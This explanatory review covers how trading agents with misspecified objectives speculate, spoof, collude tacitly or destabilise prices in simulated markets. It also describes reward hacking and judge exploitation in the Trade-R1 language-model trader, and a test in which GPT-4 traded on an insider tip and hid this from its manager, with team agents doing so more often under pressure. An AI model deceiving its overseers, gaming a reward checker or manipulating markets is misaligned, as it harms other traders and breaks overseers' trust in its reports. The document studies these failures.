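### How a lenient risk measure rewards a bet

A hedging agent manages a risk that the firm has already taken on. Suppose a bank sells a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy a share for 100 in three months. If the share ends at 110, the bank owes 10. Banks traditionally protect themselves by delta hedging, which means holding a number of shares equal to the option's delta. The delta is how much the option's value changes when the share price rises by 1. With a delta of 0.5, the bank holds half a share, so a small price rise adds about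 as much to the value of its shares as to what it owes. The bank adjusts its holding as the delta changes with the share price.

In deep hedging, a neural network chooses how many shares to hold. Training runs the network through many simulated price paths and adjusts it to minimise some risk measure of the hedging error, which is the amount owed on the option minus the value of the hedging portfolio. The network can account for trading costs and other complications that the standard delta ignores. But unlike delta hedging, it can also learn that the simulated share price tends to rise, and whether it bets on that rise depends on the risk measure.

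Many researchers use CVaR, the average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases. Two made-up strategies show why the fraction matters. A careful hedge is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1. A hedge with a bet added gains 3 in 90% of cases and loses 10 in the other 10%.

| Average loss in | Careful hedge | Hedge with a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 99% of cases | 0.01 | −1.69 |
| Worst 50% of cases | 1.00 | −0.40 |
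| Worst 5% of cases | 1.00 | 10.00 |

A negative figure is a gain. Only the strictest measure penalises the bet. The bet looks like an improvement when scored on the average of the worst 99% or even the worst half of cases, because that average includes many cases in which it pays off.

An earlier paper by Horikawa and Nakagawa claimed that deep-hedging agents respond in this way in a complete market, where traders can reproduce any option's payoff exactly. In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) tested whether real deep-hedging agents also do so in a less idealised market. They simulated a share index with a single model, fitted to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020, in which volatility changes over time and responds more strongly to falls in the price than to rises.

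They trained agents to hedge a call option sold for 3.16, with 63 trading days to run, and subtracted the delta hedge from each agent's holdings. The remainder is the position that the agent added to the standard hedge. François and colleagues call it a statistical arbitrage if it needs no initial money and the agent's own risk measure $\rho$ rates it as less risky than doing nothing:

$$\rho(-V_T) < 0,$$

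where $V_T$ is the final value of the added position. Despite the name, such a position can lose money, and sometimes a great deal. The table shows the results on 100,000 new simulated paths. The last column gives the share of the variation in the agent's holdings that the delta hedge explains.

| Training measure: average loss in | Risk of added position | Average profit of added position | Explained by delta hedge |
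|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 99% of cases | −1.306 | 1.372 | 0.3% |
| Worst 90% | −1.038 | 1.371 | 0.3% |
| Worst 80% | −0.807 | 1.371 | 0.3% |
| Worst 50% | 0.071 | 1.370 | 0.3% |
| Worst 15% | 1.208 | −0.039 | 77.3% |
| Worst 10% | 1.599 | −0.225 | 81.6% |
| Worst 5% | 2.121 | −0.369 | 80.8% |

The agents trained on lenient measures had essentially stopped hedging. Their added positions earned an average of 1.37, or 43% of the option's price, with a risk of very large losses. The agent trained on the worst half of cases narrowly missed the definition of statistical arbitrage but behaved the same way. Agents trained on the worst 15% or less stayed close to the delta hedge, and their added positions lost a little money on average. François and colleagues did not test any measure between 50% and 15%, so the point at which agents switch from betting to hedging is unknown.

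An agent in the simulated market can expect to profit by borrowing money to buy the index. In the fitted model, the index rises by about 0.06% a day, or roughly 15% a year, while the interest rate is 2.66%. The almost identical profits in the first four rows suggest that these agents all bought as much as the borrowing limit allowed. The same measures might do less harm in a market with a smaller upward trend.

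Deep hedging beat delta hedging by 1.368 on the most lenient measure but by only 0.121, or about 4%, on the strictest. The agent with the larger improvement was speculating rather than hedging, so a firm that judged these agents by their training scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Removing the drift

Whether an agent speculates depends on the simulated market as well as the risk measure, since an agent can't profit from an upward trend that the simulation does not contain. Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Hedging*, therefore propose removing the simulated market's drift instead of changing the risk measure. Drift here means the average gain from holding an asset, not drift after deployment.

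They start from a decomposition. Suppose the agent maximises exponential utility, which scores a profit of $x$ as $(1-e^{-\lambda x})/\lambda$, so that a loss lowers the score by more than an equal gain raises it. A larger $\lambda$ means greater aversion to risk. If trading is free, the agent's best strategy splits exactly into two parts:

$$a^* = a^*_{\text{hedge}} + a^*_0.$$

The first part is a clean hedge of the option. The second, $a^*_0$, is what the agent would do if it had nothing to hedge, so it is purely an attempt to make money. The split works because the exponential of a sum is a product. Let $Z$ be the value of what the firm already holds, $G_0$ the gain from the bet and $G$ the gain from the rest of the trading. Maximising utility means minimising

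$$E\left[e^{-\lambda G_0}\,e^{-\lambda(Z+G)}\right].$$

The first factor doesn't involve the option. It gives low weight to price paths where the bet did well and high weight to paths where it did badly. Under these weights, no strategy has a positive expected gain, so the agent has only hedging left to do.

In the simplest case, with one trading period and normally distributed price changes, the bet equals $\mu/(\lambda\sigma^2)$ shares, where $\mu$ is the expected gain per share and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.02$, the agent buys half a share more than the hedge requires. Doubling the risk aversion $\lambda$ halves the bet, but no finite value removes it, so a firm that uses this kind of objective can't eliminate speculation by making the agent more cautious.

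The bet also depends on $\mu$, which is very hard to estimate. If a share index has an annual volatility of 20%, ten years of data give its average annual return with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a true return of zero could easily look like 6%. Buehler and colleagues point out that the S&P 500 had risen over the previous ten years, so a machine could learn to buy the market and sell protection against falls. If the estimate of $\mu$ is wrong, the agent has added risk to the hedge without adding expected return.

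Their remedy starts by training an agent with nothing to hedge, which finds the most attractive bet in the simulated market. They then use its results to reweight the price paths. If a share rises by 10 on 60% of paths and falls by 10 on the rest, the new weights make the two outcomes equally likely, and the expected gain falls from 2 to zero. Finally, they train the hedging agent on the reweighted paths. With trading costs, the weights only need to reduce expected gains below the cost of trading, because speculative bets then lose money on average.

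Buehler and colleagues tried the method on two simulators of share and option prices. In the first, fitted to the EURO STOXX 50 index, they trained a new agent to look for profit in the reweighted market, and its gains clustered tightly around zero. In the second, they hedged an option that pays a fixed sum if the price ends above a certain level. The agent trained on the reweighted paths had fewer extreme results than one trained on the original paths. When they subtracted the bet from the original agent's strategy, its results matched those of the reweighted agent, as the decomposition predicts.

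Buehler and colleagues then altered the probabilities of the paths to see what would happen if the real market differed from the simulation. A fairly small change made the original agent's results much worse but barely changed those of the clean hedge. They chose changes that would hurt an agent relying on the drift, so the test shows the clean hedge's benefit in a bad case but does not measure how often it would matter.

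François and colleagues doubt that removing statistical arbitrage is enough to prevent speculation, because their agent trained on the worst half of cases speculated without meeting the formal definition of statistical arbitrage. This objection seems to depend on the definition, since Buehler and colleagues count any strategy with a positive expected gain. The agent's position earned 1.370 on average, so the method of Buehler and colleagues should remove the reason to take it. However, even in a market without drift, where a bet has an expected gain of zero, an agent with a very lenient risk measure has almost no reason to avoid betting, just as a market maker rewarded for plain profit has no reason to avoid inventory. A firm that removes the drift therefore still needs a reasonably strict risk measure.

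Removing the drift can also hide a real cost. Options tend to sell for more or less than their average payoff, and a bank that hedges with them pays or receives the difference. After reweighting, every instrument looks fairly priced to within trading costs, so training doesn't reward the agent for choosing a cheap hedge over an expensive one.

### A hedging agent that did not speculate

*Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) kept the drift and found no sign of speculation. The agents hedged a straddle, a call option combined with a put (the right to sell) at the same price. They could trade the share index and a second call option that expired later. The simulator reproduced the joint behaviour of the S&P 500 and its option prices from 1996 to 2020.

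The agents' objectives were probably the most important of several differences from the 2024 study. One group minimised the average squared hedging error, which penalises an unexpected gain as heavily as a loss. A second group minimised a version that ignores gains, and a third minimised the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. None of these objectives rewards a profitable bet much. The 2024 study had already found that agents trained on the third objective did not speculate.

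François and colleagues also added a penalty to the objective:

$$\rho(\text{final error}) + \lambda\,P\left(\text{shortfall exceeds } V_0 \text{ at some time}\right),$$

where the shortfall is the gap between the straddle's current value and that of the hedging portfolio, and $V_0$ is the portfolio's initial value. Their earlier work had shown that agents scored only on the final result may adopt doubling strategies, increasing their positions after each loss in the hope of winning everything back. Such a strategy usually ends well and so can score well, despite large losses along the way. The penalty makes those interim losses count. Since strict measures prevented ordinary bets without it in the 2024 study, its main contribution here may be to prevent doubling.

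The researchers tested for speculation by comparing the agents' holdings of the second option with its risk premium, the difference between the option's expected payoff and its price. An agent trying to collect the premium would buy more when it was high. The correlations were between −0.001 and −0.006, so the agents were not timing the premium. This test would miss an agent that always held the same bet, because a constant position does not vary with the premium. The researchers also looked for added positions that amounted to statistical arbitrage and reported none under any of the three measures.

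The average profits are more convincing evidence that the agents were not speculating on the upward trend, since speculation should have earned them more than the traditional hedges. The straddle was worth 7.55 on average. Without trading costs, a traditional hedge using the same instruments earned an average of 0.069, with a standard deviation of 0.811. The trained agents earned between 0.035 and 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 0.325. When the agents could trade only the index, they earned less on average than the delta hedge, and their profits again varied less.

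The line between hedging and speculation was still not perfectly clear. Early on, the agents bought less of the second option than the traditional hedge would have required, partly to avoid trading costs and partly to limit the cost of the risk premium. This can be described either as a bet that the option is overpriced or as economical hedging, though the lower risk supports the latter. The agents also made more money than the traditional hedges in a test on actual market history from 1996 to 2020, but this is weaker evidence of future performance because the simulator used to train them had been fitted to the same years.

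## Can an agent rewarded for profit learn to manipulate markets or collude?

In simulated markets, agents rewarded only for profit have learned to place misleading orders and to hold back from competing with one another, although nobody programmed them to do either. A market maker that speculates mainly endangers its own firm, whereas these agents earn extra profit at other traders' expense, so the firm may see nothing wrong in its results.

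A trading reward usually contains only what a simulator or the firm's accounts can measure at each step. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, rewards an agent with the gain or loss on each completed trade, minus a small cost for every message it sends to the exchange. Breaking a rule does not change the reward. Fines don't deter the agent either, because they arrive long after training. If a manipulative trade earns 100 today and leads to an expected fine of 300 in three years, the reward of an agent trained on daily profit includes the 100 but not the fine.

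Designers can't easily add the missing term. Byrd points out that many financial regulations refer to intent and require interpretation, and that a sequence of individually acceptable actions can be a violation. A simple penalty on individual actions would miss this kind of violation.

### An agent that learned to spoof

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they execute, often to create a false impression of supply or demand. It is illegal in the United States, where the derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one with a record $920 million settlement. Byrd asked whether a trading agent could start spoofing without anyone intending it to.

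The experiment used a simulated stock market with 1,000 slower traders and 10 high-frequency traders. The high-frequency traders predict short-term price moves from the orders waiting to execute, so misleading orders can fool them. Byrd first programmed a trader to spoof and used its records to train a detector. The detector is a neural network that scores a sequence of 20 actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing), and it misclassified 37 of about 522,000 test sequences.

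Byrd then compared agents that followed fixed rules with agents that learned from profit. One learning agent could only buy, sell or wait, so it could not spoof. Another, the unconstrained agent, could also place and cancel waiting orders. Two guided agents had the same options, but the detector influenced their learning. The table shows average results per simulated day, in dollars.

| Agent | Profit | Detector score | Result per high-frequency trader |
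|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rule | 517 | 0.000 | −1,654 |
| Learning agent unable to spoof | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 |
| Fixed spoofing rule | 48,627 | 0.842 | −158,853 |
| Unconstrained learning agent | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 |
| Guided agent, actions reranked | 21,871 | 0.043 | −83,964 |
| Guided agent, rewards reduced | 19,987 | 0.072 | −86,130 |

The last column leaves out the fastest high-frequency trader, which Byrd reports separately.

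Byrd concludes that the unconstrained agent learned to spoof. Its profit was more than 100 times the honest rule's and, like the programmed spoofer's, came mainly from the high-frequency traders. High profit alone would be weak evidence, since an agent with more possible actions should earn more. The detector score makes the conclusion fairly convincing, although the detector was trained on programmed spoofers in the same simulator and may have misclassified some of the agent's behaviour.

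Before training the agent, Byrd checked that spoofing was possible with the available actions and profitable in the experiment's market. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can find a profitable form of manipulation without guidance, but it does not show how often such opportunities exist in real markets.

Byrd's averages imply that the ten high-frequency traders together lost about $7 million a day, of which the agent received less than 1%. Nearly all the rest went to the slower traders, because the high-frequency traders were now making bad predictions. A firm that looked only at its own profit would greatly underestimate the disruption.

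### Training with a detector

Byrd tested two ways to put the missing rule into training. The first reduces the reward for a profitable trade according to the detector's score $\Theta$ for the agent's recent actions:

$$r' = r\,(1-\Theta).$$

A profit of 100 with a score of 0.9 gives a reward of 10. The second method, reranking, changes how the agent chooses actions but not its reward. The detector scores each candidate action together with the agent's recent history, and the agent becomes less likely to choose an action that would look like spoofing, even if it is valuable.

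Both methods cut the detector score by about 90%. They also removed the rare but very large losses that the unconstrained agent suffered, probably when its misleading orders executed by accident. The guided agents made about a third of the unconstrained agent's profit. Byrd concludes that they earned respectable profits without learning to spoof.

That conclusion depends heavily on the detector, because Byrd defines spoofing in this experiment as behaviour with a high detector score. The guided agents still earned about 40 times as much as the honest rule, and most of the high-frequency traders lost about 50 times as much alongside the guided agents as they did alongside the honest rule. The guided agents may have found a legitimate use for waiting orders or learned a milder kind of manipulation that the detector missed, and the results don't show which. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can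 only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises, and suggests using several detectors.

The first method is also weak when manipulation is very profitable, because it shrinks the reward for spoofing but never turns it into a penalty. If spoofing earns 60,000 a day and honest trading earns 500, the detector score has to exceed 0.99 before honest trading earns the higher reward. To rule out spoofing, a firm would need to subtract a penalty larger than the profit or remove the actions that make spoofing possible. In Byrd's market, removing those actions worked but left the agent with only $405 a day.

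### Why speculators gain by holding back

Collusion is harder to detect because a single agent's orders can look harmless. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) study speculators who know what an asset is worth and compete to profit from that knowledge. Each speculator is a separate learning algorithm that is rewarded only for its own trading profit and cannot communicate with the others.

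In each period of the simulated market, traders exchange a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. The speculators know its final value. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value, such as a need for cash. Information-insensitive investors buy more when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above. The market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders but can't tell them apart. It sets a price to limit both its inventory and the gap between the price and the asset's value.

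The speculators earn more if they all trade less, but each can gain by trading more while the others hold back. Suppose that two of them know an asset is worth 12 more than its average value, and that each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 4 units, the price rises by 8 and each earns $4 \times 4 = 16$. If they act as a cartel, each buys 3 units, the price rises by 6 and each earns $3 \times 6 = 18$. But if one buys 3, the other does best by buying 4.5, which earns 20.25 and leaves the first with 13.5.

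Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profit has moved from the competitive level towards the cartel level:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_{\text{competition}}}{\pi_{\text{cartel}} - \pi_{\text{competition}}}.$$

A $\Delta$ of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. A high $\Delta$ can correspond to a modest increase in profit. In the example, a profit of 17.5 gives $\Delta = 0.75$ but is only 9% above the competitive profit.

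The speculators learn by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each possible action in each situation. Here, a situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. With the settings Dou and colleagues chose, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the algorithm updates one entry:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\text{profit} + \rho\,Q_{\text{next}}),$$

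where $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the highest estimated value in the situation that follows, $\rho$ is the weight on future profit and $\alpha$ controls how quickly new experience replaces old. Early on, the algorithm often tries random orders. Later, it almost always picks the order with the highest estimate.

### Restraint backed by punishment

In a market with two speculators, many information-insensitive investors and very little noise trading, $\Delta$ averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 separate runs, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The speculators sustained these profits with a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously while price moves were moderate, but after an unusually large move they traded aggressively for a period or two, which lowered everyone's profit.

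This punishment makes restraint worthwhile. In the example, a speculator that buys 4.5 units instead of 3 gains 2.25 once. If both speculators then return to competition, it loses 2 in each period of punishment, so two periods make the deviation unprofitable if the rival notices it.

The algorithms learn this pattern through trial and error, without any plan to punish one another. At first, aggressive orders have the highest estimated value because the other speculators are acting at random. That estimate falls once all of them trade aggressively. Occasional experiments then show that cautious orders earn more after a moderate price move. Cautious orders also keep the next price move moderate, so the situation recurs. After a large price move, the others tend to trade aggressively, and trading aggressively remains the best response.

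Two tests support this account. Dou and colleagues disturbed the price by adding an unexpected order from the noise traders. When the extra order was about 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the speculators did not react on average. Extra orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similarly aggressive trading in the next period, as expected if a threshold triggers the response. The researchers also retrained the algorithms without access to the previous price, and $\Delta$ fell to zero. This drop is good evidence that the speculators relied on the price to monitor one another.

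### Restraint caused by a learning error

Price-trigger strategies fail when noise trading is heavy, because speculators can infer little about each other's orders from a large price move. They also fail when there are few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from the order flow, so speculators trade cautiously to conceal what they know, and their orders become too hard to infer from prices. The algorithms still earned more than competitive profits under both conditions.

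Dou and colleagues attribute this to a bias in learning. In the earlier example, one speculator buys 3 units and the other would earn most by buying 4.5. If a run of bad luck with noise traders lowers the second algorithm's estimate of the profit from the larger order to 15, it switches to buying 3 units, which earns 18. It then rarely tries the larger order again, so the estimate stays wrong. Good luck has a less lasting effect, because if the estimate rises to 25, the algorithm keeps placing the larger order until experience brings the estimate back down. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so the algorithms tend to discard them too early. They then all trade cautiously, which benefits them all.

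As a result, $\Delta$ is high when noise trading is very light or very heavy, and lower in between. Price-trigger strategies dominated when the standard deviation of noise trading was below about 3 units, and the learning bias dominated above about 20. The model's formulas imply that a speculator's typical order was somewhat over 100 units, so noise trading had to be unusually light for speculators to collude through price-trigger strategies. If either mechanism matters in practice, the learning bias may therefore matter more.

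The table compares the mechanisms. Its last row comes from a March 2025 draft in which Dou and colleagues traced the source of the extra profit.

| | Price-trigger strategy | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors | Heavy noise trading or few information-insensitive investors |
| Effect of more noise trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
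| Effect of more weight on future profit | More collusion | Little change |
| Effect of more speculators | Less collusion | Less collusion |
| Main source of the extra profit | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |

Both mechanisms made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. Dou and colleagues count both as collusion because the speculators earned more than they would have under competition, even though each could have made a short-term gain at the others' expense by trading differently. Some economists would call only the first collusion, because the speculators don't punish each other in the second.

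The distinction also affects the remedy. A perfect optimiser with unlimited data would not discard its best action, so the learning bias is closer to estimation error than to a wrong objective. But the price-trigger strategies came close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no speculator can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so better optimisation would not necessarily remove them.

### Agents that plan and the investors they exploit

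The speculators in the 2025 paper made money by trading too little. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, studies speculators that can also profit by trading too much. These speculators are trained by reinforcement learning, with an added planning module that estimates how present trades will affect later opportunities. Their market includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited capacity to correct it.

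The speculators learned to jointly push the price away from the asset's value and then unwind their positions at the feedback investors' expense. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) describes the result as a bubble followed by a crash-like reversal. As in the earlier study, the agents coordinated without communicating.

This kind of coordination should be harder to sustain than simple restraint. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator wants to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator that failed to cooperate. The agents overcame both problems in simulation by using a more elaborate set of price triggers. They converged on destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong, so the danger in a real market would depend on how many investors chase price trends and how much money arbitrageurs can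 commit to trading against them.

According to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that autonomous trading systems might learn that volatility is profitable and act to cause it. The committee also worried that many systems could adopt similar strategies and amplify market swings. OECD's *Potential Market Crisis from Autonomous AI Trading Systems* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, records the same warning. The Bank did not report that any system had done this. In the planning study, agents learned to create instability and profit from it, which makes the first concern more plausible, but the study's market was built to contain investors they could exploit.

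### How much carries over to real markets?

Critics can reasonably object that Q-learning with a small table is much simpler than a modern trading system. Dou and colleagues reply that Q-learning underlies many more advanced methods, and that giving their algorithms more information about past trading strengthened price-trigger collusion. This is a good reply for price-trigger collusion, but it doesn't help much with the learning bias, which the researchers accept better algorithms could disrupt.

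For that case, the researchers argue that firms would avoid upgrading their algorithms, because rivals would upgrade in response until everyone's profits disappeared. This argument is less persuasive, because each firm would still gain by upgrading first, just as a speculator gains by buying 4.5 units instead of 3, and the researchers don't show what would stop it from doing so.

Results from Q-learning may not apply to other kinds of trading agent. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money. Q-learning investors coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, while investors run by language models held more varied beliefs and coordinated less.

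Training also took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second, even 20 million would take more than three years of normal trading hours. Dou and colleagues answer that firms already train such systems in simulated markets before using them, and that a full experiment took at most six hours on a large computing cluster. But their speculators learned together in the same market, whereas competing firms train their systems separately. A strategy that relies on a rival recognising a particular price move may fail against a rival that learned something else.

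The March 2025 draft partly addresses this point. All the speculators in its experiments used the same algorithm with identical settings, which the researchers say helps collusion but is not essential to it. They suggest that real firms may have similar systems because they build on the same underlying models. The July version also reports experiments with speculators that learned at different speeds, so the result depends less on identical agents, but these experiments still fall far short of testing systems that different firms developed independently.

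The simulated market is simple in other ways too. The speculators know each asset's value exactly. The main experiments include only two speculators, and adding more reduces collusion. Dou and colleagues call the work a qualitative proof of concept. Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms raise fewer doubts about realism than laboratory experiments on people. That holds for the traders, since a firm could deploy the same algorithm that a researcher tests, but it doesn't make the simulated market more realistic.

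None of these studies identifies a case of learned collusion or accidental spoofing in live trading. Goldstein says that data limitations make empirical work difficult. The March draft reports that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, had said that high-frequency trading machines were already cooperating without human input, but his remark is not a documented case. The central paper, by Dou and colleagues, was also still under review in July 2025, with an invitation to revise it for the *American Economic Review*. The evidence justifies testing for these behaviours but doesn't show how common they are.

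### Does collusion mean the objective is wrong?

If a firm wants only profit, an agent that learns to collude has done what the firm wanted. In the earlier example, collusion earns 17.5 and competition earns 16. If the firm also expects collusion to cost it 2 in legal risk and lost business, collusion is worth 15.5 and the firm prefers to compete. The agent, the market and the trades are the same in both cases, but the profit reward is misspecified in the second because it ranks collusion above competition and the firm does not.

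Requiring an agent to trade within the law would not necessarily prevent collusion or manipulation, because the relevant laws depend partly on communication or intent. Dou and colleagues explain that antitrust enforcement relies on explicit communication or evidence of shared intent, and their algorithms had neither. American law defines spoofing by the intention to cancel an order, and under CFTC guidance reckless trading does not count. Byrd infers that accidental spoofing by a learning agent may not currently be a violation. A firm's agent could therefore mislead other traders while meeting its stated objective, although the firm would presumably find it harder to call the spoofing accidental once it knew what the agent was doing.

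A firm that objects to the conduct itself has to state its objective in terms of what the agent does, such as not misleading other traders and not retaliating against competition. It can test for some of this conduct before deployment. Disturbing the price in a simulation, as Dou and colleagues did, can reveal agents that punish one another, but it would not reveal the learning bias, because agents with that bias never retaliate. To detect the bias, the firm would have to compare each agent's orders with those that would earn it the most.

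## What changes when the trader is a language model?

A language model can trade by reading news and market data and writing decisions that software turns into orders. Its objective can be misspecified in training, where a reward function shapes the model as it would any other reinforcement-learning agent, or in deployment, where the firm states its goal in words, for example by telling the model to maximise returns within the law. A firm that uses a ready-made model usually controls only the instruction. Evidence on both problems comes from recorded market data and simulations, while evidence on who uses such agents comes from news reports.

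### Why a lucky trade can teach the wrong lesson

Developers can train a language model in mathematics or coding by rewarding answers that a program confirms are correct. A trade also has a measurable result, but that result depends heavily on luck. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, write the realised return as

$$r = r^* + \xi,$$

where $r^*$ is the part that the model's analysis justifies and $\xi$ is market noise.

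Suppose shares chosen by sound analysis beat the market by an average of 0.5% over ten days, with a standard deviation of 8%. Each share then has about a 52% chance of beating the market, compared with 50% for a guess. A reward based only on returns will reinforce bad reasoning almost as often as good reasoning, and it would take roughly 1,000 independent trades to tell the two apart with any confidence. Meanwhile, the model can learn a shortcut, such as buying whatever rose during the training period and inventing a justification.

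Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. By the perfect-optimiser test, though, noise alone doesn't make an objective wrong, because luck averages out over unlimited trades from the market where the firm will use the model. The problem is then closer to estimation error. But if the firm also wants reasons that a risk manager can check, a return-only reward is the wrong objective, because it scores a profitable trade the same whatever the explanation.

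### How Trade-R1 checks the reasoning

The Trade-R1 method trains a model on its reasoning as well as its returns. Sun and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, a small language model. For each trading day, the model reads a summary of Chinese financial news, market data and commentary, along with one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends. It then writes its reasoning and picks shares. The return $r$ is the portfolio's gain over the next ten days, minus the market index's gain and trading costs.

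The check first uses software to find the passages that mention each chosen share and keep those closest in meaning to the model's answer. This shortens the text to assess from about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 10,000. A second language model, the judge, then scores whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning and whether the evidence supports the decision. The average of the three scores is $s$, which runs from 0 to 1. If the model buys a retailer's shares because "profits rose" when the news reported a fall, the decision follows from the reasoning, but both scores for support from the evidence should be low.

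Sun and colleagues tried two ways to put $s$ into the reward. The first adds a fixed bonus, making the reward $r + 2s$. The second scales the return:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r > 0,\\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r \le 0.\end{cases}$$

The table applies both to a gain and a loss of 4, assuming that $r$ is in percentage points.

| Trade | Return only | Fixed bonus | Scaled return |
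|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 4, fully supported ($s=1$) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gains 4, unsupported ($s=0$) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Loses 4, fully supported | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Loses 4, unsupported | −4 | −4 | −8 |

For each input, the model writes eight answers, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Better support always helps, but luck matters more in this example, because under either formula an unsupported trade that gains 4 gets a higher reward than a fully supported trade that loses 4.

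The scaled reward also favours the riskier of two equally well-argued bets whenever $s$ is above 0.75, because gains then count for more than losses. Sun and colleagues don't discuss this side effect. A fully supported bet that is equally likely to gain or lose 4 has an average return of zero but an average reward of 1. If the possible gain and loss are both 8, the average reward rises to 2. Spooner and Savani's asymmetric dampening did the opposite for market makers, since it shrank gains and left losses unchanged.

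### What the check achieved

Sun and colleagues trained the model on Chinese data from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested it on Chinese and US data from the next four months. The table gives averages over five runs.

| | Return, China | Sharpe ratio, China | $s$, China | Return, US | Sharpe ratio, US | $s$, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | 3.31 | – | 10.4% | 2.42 | – |
| Untrained model | 32.6% | 2.79 | 0.90 | 16.9% | 2.18 | 0.77 |
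| Return only | 37.6% | 3.03 | 0.44 | 12.6% | 1.71 | 0.66 |
| Fixed bonus | 39.4% | 3.07 | 0.96 | 11.4% | 1.47 | 0.76 |
| Scaled return | 37.8% | 3.04 | 0.97 | 15.3% | 1.95 | 0.78 |

Training on returns alone raised the Chinese return by 5 percentage points and halved the reasoning score. Training with the scaled reward produced practically the same return with much better-supported reasons. This is good evidence that a firm can ask for checkable reasons without giving up profit, at least over four months of rising prices.

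The evidence that the check makes a model trade better is weak. Sun and colleagues emphasise that the scaled reward beat the return-only reward in the United States, but the lead of 2.7 points is only about 1.4 standard errors. The untrained model earned more there than any trained version. No version matched the index's Sharpe ratio in either market. In China, the version trained on the scaled reward also had the largest fall from a peak, 12.0% compared with 9.8% for the untrained model. That is consistent with the scaled reward's incentive to take risks, although the fixed-bonus version fell by almost as much without that incentive.

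### Does the checker become a new proxy?

The reasoning score is itself a proxy that the model is trained to raise. Sun and colleagues use the same score to measure reasoning quality, so a high value shows that training worked but not that other evaluators would judge the reasoning to be good. In the United States, the scaled-reward model scored 0.777 and the untrained model 0.774, which suggests that much of the improvement did not carry over to unfamiliar news.

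One of their experiments shows how a model can exploit the score $s$. It used the simpler reward $r \times s$, under which a loss of 4 gives a reward of −3.6 if $s$ is 0.9 but only −0.8 if $s$ is 0.2. The trained model's average score was 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. The model writes its reasons before the result is known, so it can exploit the score only as far as it can tell which trades are likely to lose. The scaled reward removes this incentive by penalizing poor support on losing trades too, and the model trained with it scored 0.966 on those trades.

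The first stage could also leave out evidence against the trade, because it selects passages that resemble the model's answer. The judge's assessment can't show whether the stated reasons led to the decision, since a model could pick last year's winning stocks from memory and then find accurate news to justify them. Even a well-supported argument may rest on news that the share price already reflects.

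Performance depends heavily on the quality of the judge. When the judge had to read the whole input at once, the trained model earned 26.5% in China, less than the untrained model. Sun and colleagues also stopped training at a preset point and leave open whether longer training would teach the model to fool the judge. A firm could check for this by having people, or a judge not used in training, grade a sample of the reasoning as training continues. If the training score rises while the independent grades fall, the model is learning to exploit flaws in the training judge.

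### When the objective is an instruction

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4, then a leading language model, manage a simulated investment portfolio. The model was under pressure to perform and received an inside tip about a coming merger. Nobody told it to lie, but it often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager.

The test became a well-known example of deception by a language model, but people dispute what it shows about the model's own aims. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) points out that the prompt supplied both the role and the goal, and that rewording the instructions substantially changed how often the model made the trade. Shkolnikov concludes that the test doesn't show that the model developed a deceptive aim of its own. An illegal trade does a firm the same damage whatever caused it, but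 the cause affects the remedy. If the instructions led to the trade, better instructions may prevent it.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with the same scenario. It combined four instructions with five kinds of pressure and ran each combination 100 times on seven openly available models. It also compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and the third made the trade and reported to the manager. The table shows how often the single agent and the team traded on the tip, averaged over the models and instructions.

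| Pressure | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the target brings layoffs, closure and possible deletion of the agent | 41.5% | 95.6% |
| Regulators are likely to detect the trade | 22.1% | 61.5% |
| Regulators are unlikely to detect the trade | 45.4% | 67.5% |
| The agent has already refused on ethical grounds | 33.1% | 59.7% |
| The agent has already refused for fear of punishment | 35.0% | 57.0% |

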